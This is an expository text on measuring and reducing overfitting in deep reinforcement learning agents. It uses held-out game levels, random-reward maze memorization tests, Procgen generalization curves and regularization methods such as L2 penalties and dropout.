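The 100 per cent win rate on the last level of Missile Command is misleading. The player wins by keeping at least one city standing, and that level has more cities than missiles, so any agent wins. Averaging this result with those from the other two levels would give a held-out win rate of 34 per cent for an agent that had learned almost nothing transferable. Running a random agent on each test level beforehand would identify such levels.

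In the two Seaquest rows, A2C's win rate on level 4 rose from 10 to 100 per cent when level 3 replaced level 1 in training. Level 3 releases divers five times as often as the other levels, and the player earns 1,000 points for bringing four divers to the surface at once. The 100 per cent covers only two of the three training runs, because Balla and colleagues left out one that failed to learn. A researcher who tried only one of these training sets could have concluded that A2C generalises well or badly on Seaquest, depending on which set it was.

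Three held-out levels are enough to reveal a failure as large as the one in Zelda, but too few to estimate how often an agent would win on hand-made levels in general. Ye and colleagues had two people design 45 more Zelda levels. Their standard agent won 76.7 per cent of episodes on its five training levels and 0.4 per cent on the 45 new ones. A score on 45 levels is much firmer evidence than a score on one or three.

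### Allowing practice on the test levels

In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), Nichol, Pfau and colleagues built a larger benchmark from three commercial Sonic games. The games are divided into zones, and levels within a zone tend to share objects and textures but have different layouts. Of 58 levels, they held out 11 for testing by choosing zones at random and then one level from each. The training set contains at least one other level from each of these zones, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can handle new layouts of mostly familiar parts, not how it would do in an unfamiliar zone.

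An agent may keep learning for one million time steps on each test level, so the test isn't zero-shot. Its score is the mean return over all the episodes in that period. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Four people also played each test level for one hour, after practicing on the training levels for two hours.

| Player | Score without the training levels | Score after using the training levels |
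|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow (a successor to DQN) | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| JERK (replays action sequences) | 1,904 | not applicable |
| People | not applicable | 7,438 |

A score here reflects both what the agent learned on the training levels and what it learned on the test levels. The two can be separated by comparing the same algorithm's scores with and without prior training. Prior training doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8 per cent.

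The benchmark also leaves room for memorization during the test. An episode lasts at most 4,500 steps, so a million steps allow at least 222 attempts at the same level. JERK does not use the screen as input. It runs right, jumps at random, and increasingly replays the action sequence that has earned the most reward. It beat PPO trained from scratch, even though the environment uses a form of sticky actions. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization. A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that an agent learns new levels quickly, which is useful, but not that it could play them without practice.

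Nichol and colleagues also tested copies of the PPO agent saved while it was learning the training levels. Its zero-shot score on the test levels barely rose after the first few million steps. Its score after practising on the test levels improved until about 50 million steps and then levelled off, while its performance on the training levels continued to rise. They suggest that overfitting starts at around that point.

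### When a third set is needed

An evaluator might want to stop training at that 50-million-step point, but finding it requires levels outside the training set. If those are the test levels, the final score will be too high. Evaluators can avoid this by using a third group, the validation levels, to make choices such as when to stop, which settings to use or which saved copy of the agent to keep, and leaving the test levels unused until the end. An evaluator who fixes every choice in advance and runs the test once doesn't need validation levels.

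OpenAI faced this problem when it ran a competition on the Sonic games, the *Retro Contest* (2018). Entrants could train on anything, and their algorithms then had a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, on each unseen level. According to *Retro Contest Results*, 229 teams submitted entries and received 4,448 evaluations on five leaderboard levels, each with a score and a video. They could easily have overfitted to those five levels, so the organizers ranked the top ten entrants on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The order changed only a little, and the leader stayed in first place. The leaderboard had therefore been fairly reliable, but the organizers could not have known that without the new levels.

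A researcher with a level generator can produce validation levels with almost no effort by using another batch of seeds. When a game has only five hand-made levels, each one used for validation is unavailable for training or testing. If a researcher picks the better Seaquest pair by its results on the remaining levels, those levels have served as validation, and none are left for a test.

Validation levels should also come from the same source as the levels the agent will eventually play. If an agent is meant to play hand-made Zelda levels, validating on generated levels could favour whichever version of the agent relies most on the key being far from the start.

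## Testing for memorization with random mazes and random rewards

Testing an agent on held-out levels can show that it fails on new levels, but not how many levels its network could memorize. There was some reason to expect this number to be small, since the networks in deep reinforcement learning are usually smaller than those in supervised learning, and an agent sees a huge number of different states during training. In their 2018 study of overfitting, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured the number directly, using mazes in which an agent could score well only by memorizing them.

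### The mazes

Each maze is a grid with five objects. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses 1 point, and every bump into a wall or obstacle subtracts 0.01. The best possible return is 2.1, from taking both good objects and then the key. An untrained agent that moves at random gets a negative return on average, because it often runs out of time.

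The mazes come in three versions. BASIC is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. BLOCKS is a 13 by 13 room with eight single-cell obstacles in random places. TUNNEL is also 13 by 13, but has internal walls that form long corridors. A seed fixes the layout of each level. The agent sees the whole maze, with the walls, each object and its own position on separate layers of the input.

The agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method in which several workers play separate copies of the game and update one shared network. Four workers trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Zhang and colleagues added a fifth worker that repeatedly copied the latest network and used it to play held-out levels. It sent back no gradients, the corrections that change a network's parameters, so the held-out levels could not influence training. This let the researchers compare training and held-out returns throughout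 roughly a billion steps.

On all three kinds of maze, the best agents reached the maximum return in training, however many levels they trained on. On BASIC, agents with convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters, averaged −0.1 on held-out levels after training on 10 levels. Their average rose to 1.2 with 100 training levels, 2.0 with 1,000, and 2.1 with 10,000. Held-out returns were lower on the harder mazes. A few agents with small training sets got worse on held-out levels as training went on.

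### Making the rewards random

The random-reward test changes only the training levels. In each level, the program reverses the sign of each object's reward with probability p. In one maze, for example, the diamond might be worth -1 point and the bomb +1. The level's seed determines the reversals, so an agent that returns to the same maze finds the same rewards. The program then rescales the rewards so that the best possible return is still 2.1, and it redraws the signs if every object's reward is negative.

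At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't predict whether it is good or bad, so training on a thousand mazes doesn't help an agent guess the rewards in the next one. An agent could still learn skills that work in every maze, such as getting around walls and reaching the key before time runs out. But an agent that learned only these skills would have an average return close to 0, because the key's reward, whether positive or negative, is usually very small. A training return well above 0 therefore means that the agent has memorized which objects are good in which maze.

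It can do this because the layout identifies the level. There are more than ten billion ways to place the agent and five objects in the BASIC room, so two levels will almost never look the same at the start. The network has to link each layout to its own set of reward signs.

The table gives the results for convolutional networks on BASIC, with the training return before the slash and the held-out return after it.

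| Training levels | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, the training return barely changes from left to right, while the held-out return falls from 2.0 to −0.1.

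A thousand levels contain 4,000 arbitrary reward signs for the four larger objects, and the agents at p = 0.5 must have learned most of them to reach a training return of 2.0. With 10,000 levels the training return fell to 1.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the network running out of capacity. The shortfall was worse on TUNNEL, but agents there still did much better in training than an untrained agent would.

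The middle columns are harder to interpret because the held-out levels always keep their normal rewards, so they no longer come from the same distribution as the training levels. This difference should favour an agent that has learned what each object is usually worth. At p = 0.2, going from 1,000 to 10,000 training levels lowered the training return from 2.0 to 1.6 but raised the held-out return from 1.1 to 1.5. It seems the network could memorize most of the exceptions with 1,000 levels but had to rely more on the general rule with 10,000.

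### What the test measures

The random-reward test measures how much a network can memorize when memorizing is the only way to earn a high return, not how much it memorizes when it could learn a general rule instead. The convolutional networks could memorize 1,000 random levels, yet after training on 1,000 regular levels they scored 2.0 on new ones. They did overfit when trained on ten regular levels, but this was detected by testing them on held-out levels, not by the random-reward test.

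Research on image classification supports the distinction. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network from 100 different starting points and checked it after one pass through the data. On real data, it consistently got some examples right and others wrong, which suggests that it was learning simple patterns shared by many examples. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could make random data harder to fit without hurting performance on new real images. A network's ability to memorize is therefore a reason to test for overfitting, but it isn't evidence that the network has overfitted.

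Networks that memorize can also disagree with one another on new data. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different initial parameters on the same images with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less. An evaluator could similarly train several agents on the same levels and compare their actions on new levels. However, Attri and Guth studied only classifiers, and agents may also disagree for harmless reasons, such as collecting two good objects in a different order.

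Memorization is not always harmful either. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gave each training example an extra random label and measured how well a classifier could predict it. Using this measure to discourage memorization during training improved performance on new data in some cases and worsened it in others, depending on the data set and training setup. Measuring memorization therefore can't replace measuring the held-out return.

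### Inductive bias

If the same networks can memorize random mazes and generalize on regular ones, their capacity alone can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. Many policies score 2.1 on ten training mazes, and inductive bias affects which one the agent learns.

They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. As *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) explains, a fully connected layer learns separate weights for each position in an image, while a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere. A diamond in the corner and a diamond in the middle of the room are therefore unrelated inputs to a fully connected network. In ten training levels the diamond occupies at most ten different cells, so the network never trains directly on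 a diamond in any other cell. A convolutional filter that detects a diamond in one cell can detect it in all of them. This helps in the regular mazes, where a diamond is worth 1 point wherever it lies, but it is much less useful when the diamond's value depends on the level.

| Network | Held-out return after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 regular levels | Training return on 10,000 levels with p = 0.5 |
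|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.6, 0.9, 1.6, 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional | −0.1, 1.2, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Larger convolutional | −0.3, 1.4, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.6 |

The larger convolutional networks memorized more random levels than the fully connected networks did, but still generalized better on regular mazes. Their good returns on held-out mazes therefore can't have come from being too small to memorize.

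The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues did not test a game in which a fixed rule determines an object's value from its position. Convolutional networks should lose some of their advantage in such a game. They also acknowledge that nobody has a general formal way to describe how well a network's bias matches a task. Without one, it is hard to predict which network will generalize best in an unfamiliar game.

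Later work on Procgen fits the explanation. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) modified a standard convolutional network by averaging each final feature map over the whole image, which makes the output less sensitive to where things are. Their largest version scored 17 per cent higher on unseen levels than the standard network, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. The gains were greatest in games where the view does not follow the player, so the player's position on the screen varies. They think reduced sensitivity to position may be the main cause, but the change also removed most of the weights from one large layer, which could have helped in other ways.

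Larger networks don't always memorize more, although the maze results suggest they do. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) tested memorization with a simple control problem. Each level turned the problem's state into an image in a different random way, so an agent could succeed only by memorizing each level's images. A plain convolutional network with about 600,000 parameters memorized 30 levels but not 50. An IMPALA network with 622,000 parameters, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, memorized two levels but not five. An IMPALA network with 823,000 parameters couldn't memorize even two.

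On CoinRun the order is reversed, and the larger IMPALA network generalizes best of the three. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra layers with shortcut connections discourage memorization. But a network that can't fit two levels may just be hard to train on such images, so the test doesn't show that it tends to learn general rules.

### Why added randomness missed the problem

Zhang and colleagues also tested sticky actions, with a stickiness of 0.25, and random starts, which are both meant to detect blind replay by adding randomness. A random start puts the agent in a different cell of the maze but leaves the walls, objects and rewards in place.

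Neither prevented memorization when the agents trained with it. On BASIC, both raised held-out returns a little, but the agents still learned random-reward levels almost perfectly. On BLOCKS, combining them made it harder to fit large numbers of random levels. On TUNNEL, the training returns hardly changed, and serious overfitting remained.

The researchers then trained agents without added randomness and introduced it only when scoring them on their training levels. On BASIC, agents trained on ten levels kept high returns with sticky actions, random starts, or both. The same agents did badly on held-out levels.

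The agents coped with sticky actions much as the recognizer did in the three-by-three mazes once it checked its position before each move. A sticky action changes the agent's route but not the maze, and it usually moves the agent only a cell or so off course, into a state much like those it met in training. A3C agents also choose their actions partly at random, so they have already made many small detours in training. In one episode in a familiar maze, an agent trained on ten TUNNEL levels tried to go right, but the environment moved it up. It came back down and tried again, was pushed too far down, but still collected everything it needed.

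Even a stickiness of 0.99 did not stop this agent. In the version of the rule used here, the environment repeats the action the agent chose on the previous step, so nearly every choice still takes effect, one step late. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the action the environment last carried out. At 0.99, that version leaves an agent standing still almost all the time, and every agent fails. Under either version, increasing stickiness changed the returns of agents trained on 10 levels in almost the same way as those of agents trained on 10,000 levels, so no setting could separate the agents that had overfitted from those that had not.

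Random starts are a larger disturbance, and they sometimes work. When the agent trained on ten TUNNEL levels started in another part of a maze it knew, it got stuck in a corner and kept bumping into walls until time ran out. But an agent trained on 1,000 levels with completely random rewards had no such trouble. It had learned to navigate, and it had memorized which objects were good in that maze. Random starts can reveal that an agent knows only certain routes, but not that its knowledge of the rewards is useless elsewhere. (These episodes are hand-picked examples, though they agree with the average scores.)

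Varied starts are more useful as a training aid. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) had agents explore for a while at the start of each training episode, and returns on unseen levels improved on several benchmarks. In one of their examples, the background colour predicts the right action along the best route through each training level. Away from those routes it doesn't, so an agent that explores there can't rely on colour. Cobbe and colleagues likewise found that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on CoinRun improved its play on new levels. In both cases, the researchers needed held-out levels to see the improvement.

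### How far the results apply

The number of levels that the agents memorized applies only to these mazes. The agent could see the whole layout at once, nothing moved except the agent, and the objects were already on separate layers. An agent playing a game with a scrolling screen might memorize far fewer than 1,000 levels, or it might memorize more. The result about added randomness needs less support, because one counterexample is enough. If sticky actions can fail to reveal severe overfitting in an empty room, a good score with sticky actions in a complicated game doesn't rule it out.

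Zhang and colleagues used only A3C, but the basic finding does not depend on that algorithm. At about the same time, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that agents using a variant of DQN or PPO could memorize random rewards in two control tasks, at least from a single starting state. Cobbe and colleagues found overfitting with PPO in their own maze game, RandomMazes.

The amount of memorization probably depends on the algorithm. DQN uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of a state towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that temporal-difference learning tends to produce networks in which an update for one state has little effect on others. In their experiments such networks often memorized, whereas in image classification a similarly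 weak effect tended to go with good generalization. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likens the updates of value-based agents to those of a lookup table, and reports that training a policy directly spreads the effect of an update much more widely. A3C is an actor-critic method, which combines value learning with direct policy training, so its results may not predict how much DQN would memorize in the same mazes.

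For each setting, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 training jobs with randomly chosen network designs and learning rates, and both tables average the returns of the three jobs with the highest training returns. This selection is reasonable for measuring capacity, since it removes runs that failed to learn, but it doesn't show how much a typical run would memorize. They did not use held-out returns to choose the runs, so the selection should not have inflated those scores directly. However, the returns for 10 and for 1,000 levels may come from networks of different depths, and the tables give no measure of spread. The rise from −0.1 to 2.0 on regular mazes is far too large to be explained this way, but the small difference between −0.1 and −0.3, for the two sizes of convolutional network after ten levels, could easily be due to chance.

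## Measuring how the gap shrinks as training levels are added

On the simplest regular mazes, Zhang and colleagues' agents failed on new levels after training on 10 levels but played them almost perfectly after training on 10,000. A generalization curve covers the range between, plotting training and held-out scores against the number of training levels. It shows how many levels an agent needs before it stops overfitting.

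### Drawing a curve for CoinRun

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a training budget, usually a number of time steps, and give every agent the same one.
2. Generate training sets of different sizes and train a new agent on each. If the generator allows it, train another agent that gets a new level in every episode.
3. Freeze each agent and measure its mean return over many episodes, both on its training levels and on levels it has never seen.
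4. Repeat everything with newly generated training sets, because a small set may happen to be unusually easy or unrepresentative.

Cobbe and colleagues followed this procedure with CoinRun. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and an episode also ends after 1,000 steps. Each level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects its size and number of obstacles. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the character, with two small squares in a corner that show the character's velocity.

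"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" measures the gap in the game CoinRun. Each of its five runs trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps, eight on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on unlimited levels. An agent's score is the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which it reaches the coin.

They also compared Nature-CNN, the plain three-layer convolutional network from the 2015 DQN paper, with IMPALA, which is deeper and has shortcut connections. The table gives training and held-out scores and the gaps between them, calculated before rounding.

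| Training levels | IMPALA, train / held out | Gap | Nature-CNN, train / held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 |

With 100 training levels, the Nature-CNN and IMPALA networks overfit equally badly, but IMPALA improved much faster as the training set grew. IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels did slightly better on new levels than Nature-CNN agents trained on 4,000.

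The number of levels needed also depends on how large a gap the evaluator will tolerate. These are the smallest training sets in the experiment that brought the average gap below a given size:

| Gap below | IMPALA | Nature-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 points | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 point | 8,000 | More than 16,000 |

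The gap can shrink because the agent gets worse at its training levels. When the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap for Nature-CNN shrank by 31 points. About 21 points came from better play on new levels, and the other 10 came from worse play on the training levels. The gap for IMPALA shrank by 32.5 points, of which 31 came from better play on new levels.

The theoretical bound of Bertran and colleagues is a poor guide to how many levels a particular agent will need, even when the gap on a small training set is known. If everything else in the bound stays the same, it shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of levels, so forty times as many levels would reduce it to about a sixth. From 100 to 4,000 levels, the measured gap fell to about an eighteenth for IMPALA but only to about a third for Nature-CNN.

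### Games that need memory and search

Cobbe and colleagues plotted the same curve for two other games. In RandomMazes, each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins across a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent often has to explore and retrace its steps.

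For both games, the agents used the IMPALA network with an added LSTM, which carries information from one time step to the next and so gives the agent a memory. The agents trained for 256 million steps on RandomMazes and 2 billion on CoinRun-Platforms, with three runs for each training set size.

| Game | Training levels | Train | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomMazes (% solved) | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
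| | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| | 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| CoinRun-Platforms (points) | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| | 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| | 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

With 16,000 training levels, the gap was 0.3 points on CoinRun and 11.7 on RandomMazes. Getting it below 2 points took 4,000 levels on CoinRun and 64,000 on RandomMazes, even though the mazes look much simpler.

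Memory may be part of the reason. The memory an agent needs to search a maze can also help it recognize which maze it is in. If the training set is small, a few turns may be enough to identify the layout, and the agent can then go straight to the goal. Discounting favours this quicker route, as in the three small mazes. Cobbe and colleagues say only that the need to recall past experience creates new difficulties for generalization, and that LSTMs may not be well suited to it. They do report one comparison within a single game, CoinRun, where agents that had to work out their velocity from memory or from several recent frames generalized less well than agents that could read it off the screen.

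The comparison between CoinRun and RandomMazes doesn't isolate memory, because the layouts and networks also differ. A cleaner experiment would keep the mazes and network the same and change only how much of the maze the agent can see. There is also some evidence that finding a route is hard to generalize even when memory isn't needed. Two games in the Procgen suite, Maze and Heist, normally show the agent the whole layout, but *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes them as the suite's hardest games for generalization and reports that, until recently, methods had improved only slightly on a random walk in them.

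On CoinRun-Platforms, the gap had almost disappeared by 6,400 levels, roughly as on CoinRun, so games that require memory and search do not always need more levels to close it. The held-out score kept rising after that, from 11.4 with 6,400 levels to 15.9 with unlimited levels. An evaluator who stopped adding levels when the gap closed would have ended with a score more than a quarter lower than unlimited levels gave.

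### Procgen and its sixteen games

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) added 15 others, all with the same image size and set of 15 actions. In StarPilot, for example, the player dodges and shoots enemies, and in Heist, collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. Procgen's version of CoinRun is harder than the original because it does not display the character's velocity, so the two versions' scores are not comparable.

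"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment in which PPO agents were trained on each game for 200 million steps, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and four runs per size. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. In a few games the gap was fairly small only because the agents did badly on both.

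Another experiment was closer to the usual Atari set-up. Every episode began on the same level, and the agent moved through a fixed sequence of levels until it failed. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent at the first several. Tests with the levels in random order showed that, despite this apparent progress, the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

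### Why more levels can raise the training score

In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because the network has more examples to fit. The Nature-CNN agents mostly followed this pattern on CoinRun. But on CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In many Procgen games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. This is surprising because an agent with more levels gets less practice on each one.

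Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. The generator produces both easy and hard levels, and an agent can learn a skill on an easy level and then use it on a harder one. This works only if the skill carries over between levels, which is more likely when the agent trains on many of them. Generalization between training levels then improves the training score.

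An appendix to the Procgen paper puts more emphasis on exploration. An agent can't learn from a reward it never finds, and a varied set of levels is likely to include some where the reward is easy to reach. To show the opposite extreme, the researchers trained PPO on a single hard level from each of eight games. It earned no reward on any of them in 200 million steps.

The dip on CoinRun-Platforms might also occur because 1,600 levels are too many for the network to memorize well but too few to teach it a general strategy. Nobody has tested this on CoinRun-Platforms, though Zhang and colleagues saw training returns fall when their networks had to memorize 10,000 random mazes.

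Several experiments could help separate these explanations:

- To test for a curriculum, train some agents on levels of mixed difficulty and others on the same number of hard levels, then compare them on hard levels that both groups trained on. CoinRun's difficulty setting would make this easy.
- To test for exploration, start some episodes close to the reward. If training scores no longer rise with the number of levels, finding the reward was probably the main obstacle.
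- To test for limited memory, use a larger network. The dip should then move to a larger training set.

The closest existing evidence comes from changing how often agents practise each level. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) chose levels according to an estimate of how much the agent could still learn from them. This improved generalization on 10 of the 16 Procgen games, and in games with infrequent rewards the agents moved on to harder levels as they improved. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that on one MiniGrid task, an agent that practised 6,000 levels in this way did better on test levels than an agent that drew levels at random from about 4 billion.

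These results show that a good curriculum can make up for having fewer levels, but they aren't evidence that a curriculum caused the rise in training scores, since the agents on those curves drew their training levels at random.

### The standard protocols

Measuring the full curve for 16 games takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend using a single number of training levels. On the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about an eighth of the computation. To average across games, they rescale each game's return so that 0 is roughly what a policy earns without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible return.

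The standard test uses 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize near that number. It therefore deliberately uses too few levels to close the gap in most games. The test is useful for comparing methods, but the best method with 200 or 500 levels may not be the best with 10,000.

The training levels are such a small part of the full range of seeds that their overlap with the test levels hardly matters, but an evaluator can avoid it completely. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on levels 0 to 199 and tests them on levels from 200 upwards. Some papers also change the number of training steps. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) train for 100 million steps on the hard setting, half the original number.

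A gap from one of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play's score for eight games on the easy setting. After 25 million steps on 200 levels of Heist, PPO agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels they scored 3.00, and random play scored 3.15. The agents had learned a good deal about their training levels, but nothing that measurably helped on new ones. Agents trained for 8 million steps had a smaller gap but were no better than random play on new levels either.

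Some CoinRun scores also look less impressive when compared with random or blind play. In Keshari's test, random play reached the coin in about a third of episodes, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a policy trained without seeing the screen reaches it in about half. If the original CoinRun is similar, the agents that solved 67 per cent of new levels after training on 100 did only moderately better than a blind policy.

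Keshari also found that the gap depends on how the evaluator turns the policy into actions. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, and the evaluator can sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. On Miner, a digging game, sampling gave a held-out score of 5.93 and a gap of 1.55. Always taking the most likely action gave a held-out score of 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play, and a smaller gap of 0.61. All points on a generalization curve should therefore use the same method.

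### Fewer levels in MiniGrid

Closing the gap can take far fewer training levels in simpler environments. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,000 levels were enough on four MiniGrid tasks. For comparison, it cites the original Procgen curves for the platform games Ninja and Climber, where agents needed more than 10,000.

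They attribute the difference to Procgen's greater variety. A MiniGrid agent receives a seven-by-seven grid of codes for nearby objects, while a Procgen agent has to interpret images whose backgrounds and objects change from level to level. The MiniGrid tasks also involve searching rooms that the agent can see only in part, so an agent with limited vision does not always need tens of thousands of training levels.

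The comparison is only rough, though. The Procgen agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, while the MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a different method, which rewarded exploration and had the agents imitate their own best episodes. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm in both environments and train until the scores stopped improving.

### What a fixed training budget confounds

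When every agent trains for the same number of steps, an agent with more levels plays each level less often. Cobbe and colleagues give the average length of a CoinRun episode as 100 steps, so an agent trained for 256 million steps plays about 2.56 million episodes. With 100 training levels, it plays each level about 25,600 times. With 16,000 it plays each about 160 times, and with unlimited levels it plays each once.

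The curve therefore mixes the effects of more variety and less repetition. The rise in held-out scores still holds, since the agents with more levels did better on new ones despite practising each training level less. But the gap is harder to interpret, because less practice can lower the training score by itself.

Keeping the number of visits per level constant would remove this problem, but giving the agent trained on 16,000 levels as many visits to each as the agent trained on 100 would take about 41 billion steps. Alternatively, the evaluator could stop training on 100 levels after 1.6 million steps, but the agent would probably have learned very little by then.

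A more practical check is to save copies of each agent during training and plot its training and test scores over time. If the training score is still rising at the end, the gap may not have reached its final size. On CoinRun-Platforms, for example, agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 after 2 billion steps but eventually reached about 20 after roughly 6 billion.

### Larger networks and endless new levels

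Recent work has improved the scores of agents trained on the standard 200 Procgen levels, but it hasn't closed the gap. Trumpp and colleagues tested wider networks and sharper images on all 16 games, with five runs per game. Training scores were about 0.9 in most configurations. The best held-out score was 0.674, from the widest version of Impoola, the network with averaged feature maps described earlier. The best for a standard IMPALA network was 0.527. Increasing the image size from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels reduced the gap for the widest Impoola network from about 0.3 to 0.23. Agents trained on unlimited levels gained less from sharper images.

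In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the network several recent frames at once, let its filters span time as well as space, and added more filters. These changes reduced the optimality gap on Procgen, which measures how far scores fall short of a target, from 0.58 to 0.36. The optimality gap can shrink even if the generalization gap, the difference between training and held-out scores, stays the same.

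Planning may also reduce the number of levels an agent needs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a planning agent called Skipper and a baseline that did not plan on training sets of different sizes, then compared them on out-of-distribution tests. The baseline matched Skipper only when it trained on a different task in every episode, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

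When every training episode uses a new level, the agent can't overfit to a fixed set, and its training score measures how well it plays unfamiliar levels. But it may still stop improving long before it plays well. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues studied this problem in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), using Kinetix, a suite of simulated physics tasks. PPO learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel, and in their experiments nearly every copy contained a different generated task. With the usual settings, agents stopped improving before 10 billion steps, and their performance later declined.

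Increasing the number of copies of the environment 512-fold, to more than a million, let the agents keep improving up to a trillion steps. Beukman and colleagues think the earlier agents stalled because each update changed the policy too much, given how noisy the data were. More copies provide more data for each update and, in PPO, keep the policy closer to its previous version. Each update also includes a greater variety of tasks, which may have helped.

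## Narrowing the gap when the number of levels is fixed

Training on more levels is the surest way to close the gap, but sometimes no more are available. A commercial game, for example, may have only a few dozen stages and no level generator. Researchers can then change the network, the training objective, or how the agent trains on the levels it has. Cobbe and colleagues tried all three on CoinRun with a fixed set of 500 training levels. IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels had scored about 18 points lower on new levels than agents trained on unlimited levels, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

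### Methods borrowed from supervised learning

With 500 levels, IMPALA had already done much better than Nature-CNN. A larger IMPALA network, with five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many filters in each layer, did better still. Beyond that size, the gains became small and training could take much longer.

Cobbe and colleagues then returned to the three-block network and added four standard forms of regularization.

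An L2 penalty adds w · Σθ² to the loss that training minimizes, where θ stands for the network's weights and w sets the penalty's strength. A large weight must then improve the agent's results enough to outweigh the penalty it adds, which is less likely if it helps on only a few levels. "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" tested values of w up to 0.00025, and 0.0001 worked best.

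Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, keeps it from depending on one unit that recognizes a particular level. Dropout worked best at a probability of 0.1, but it narrowed the gap less than the L2 penalty did. It also slowed learning so much that the agents trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

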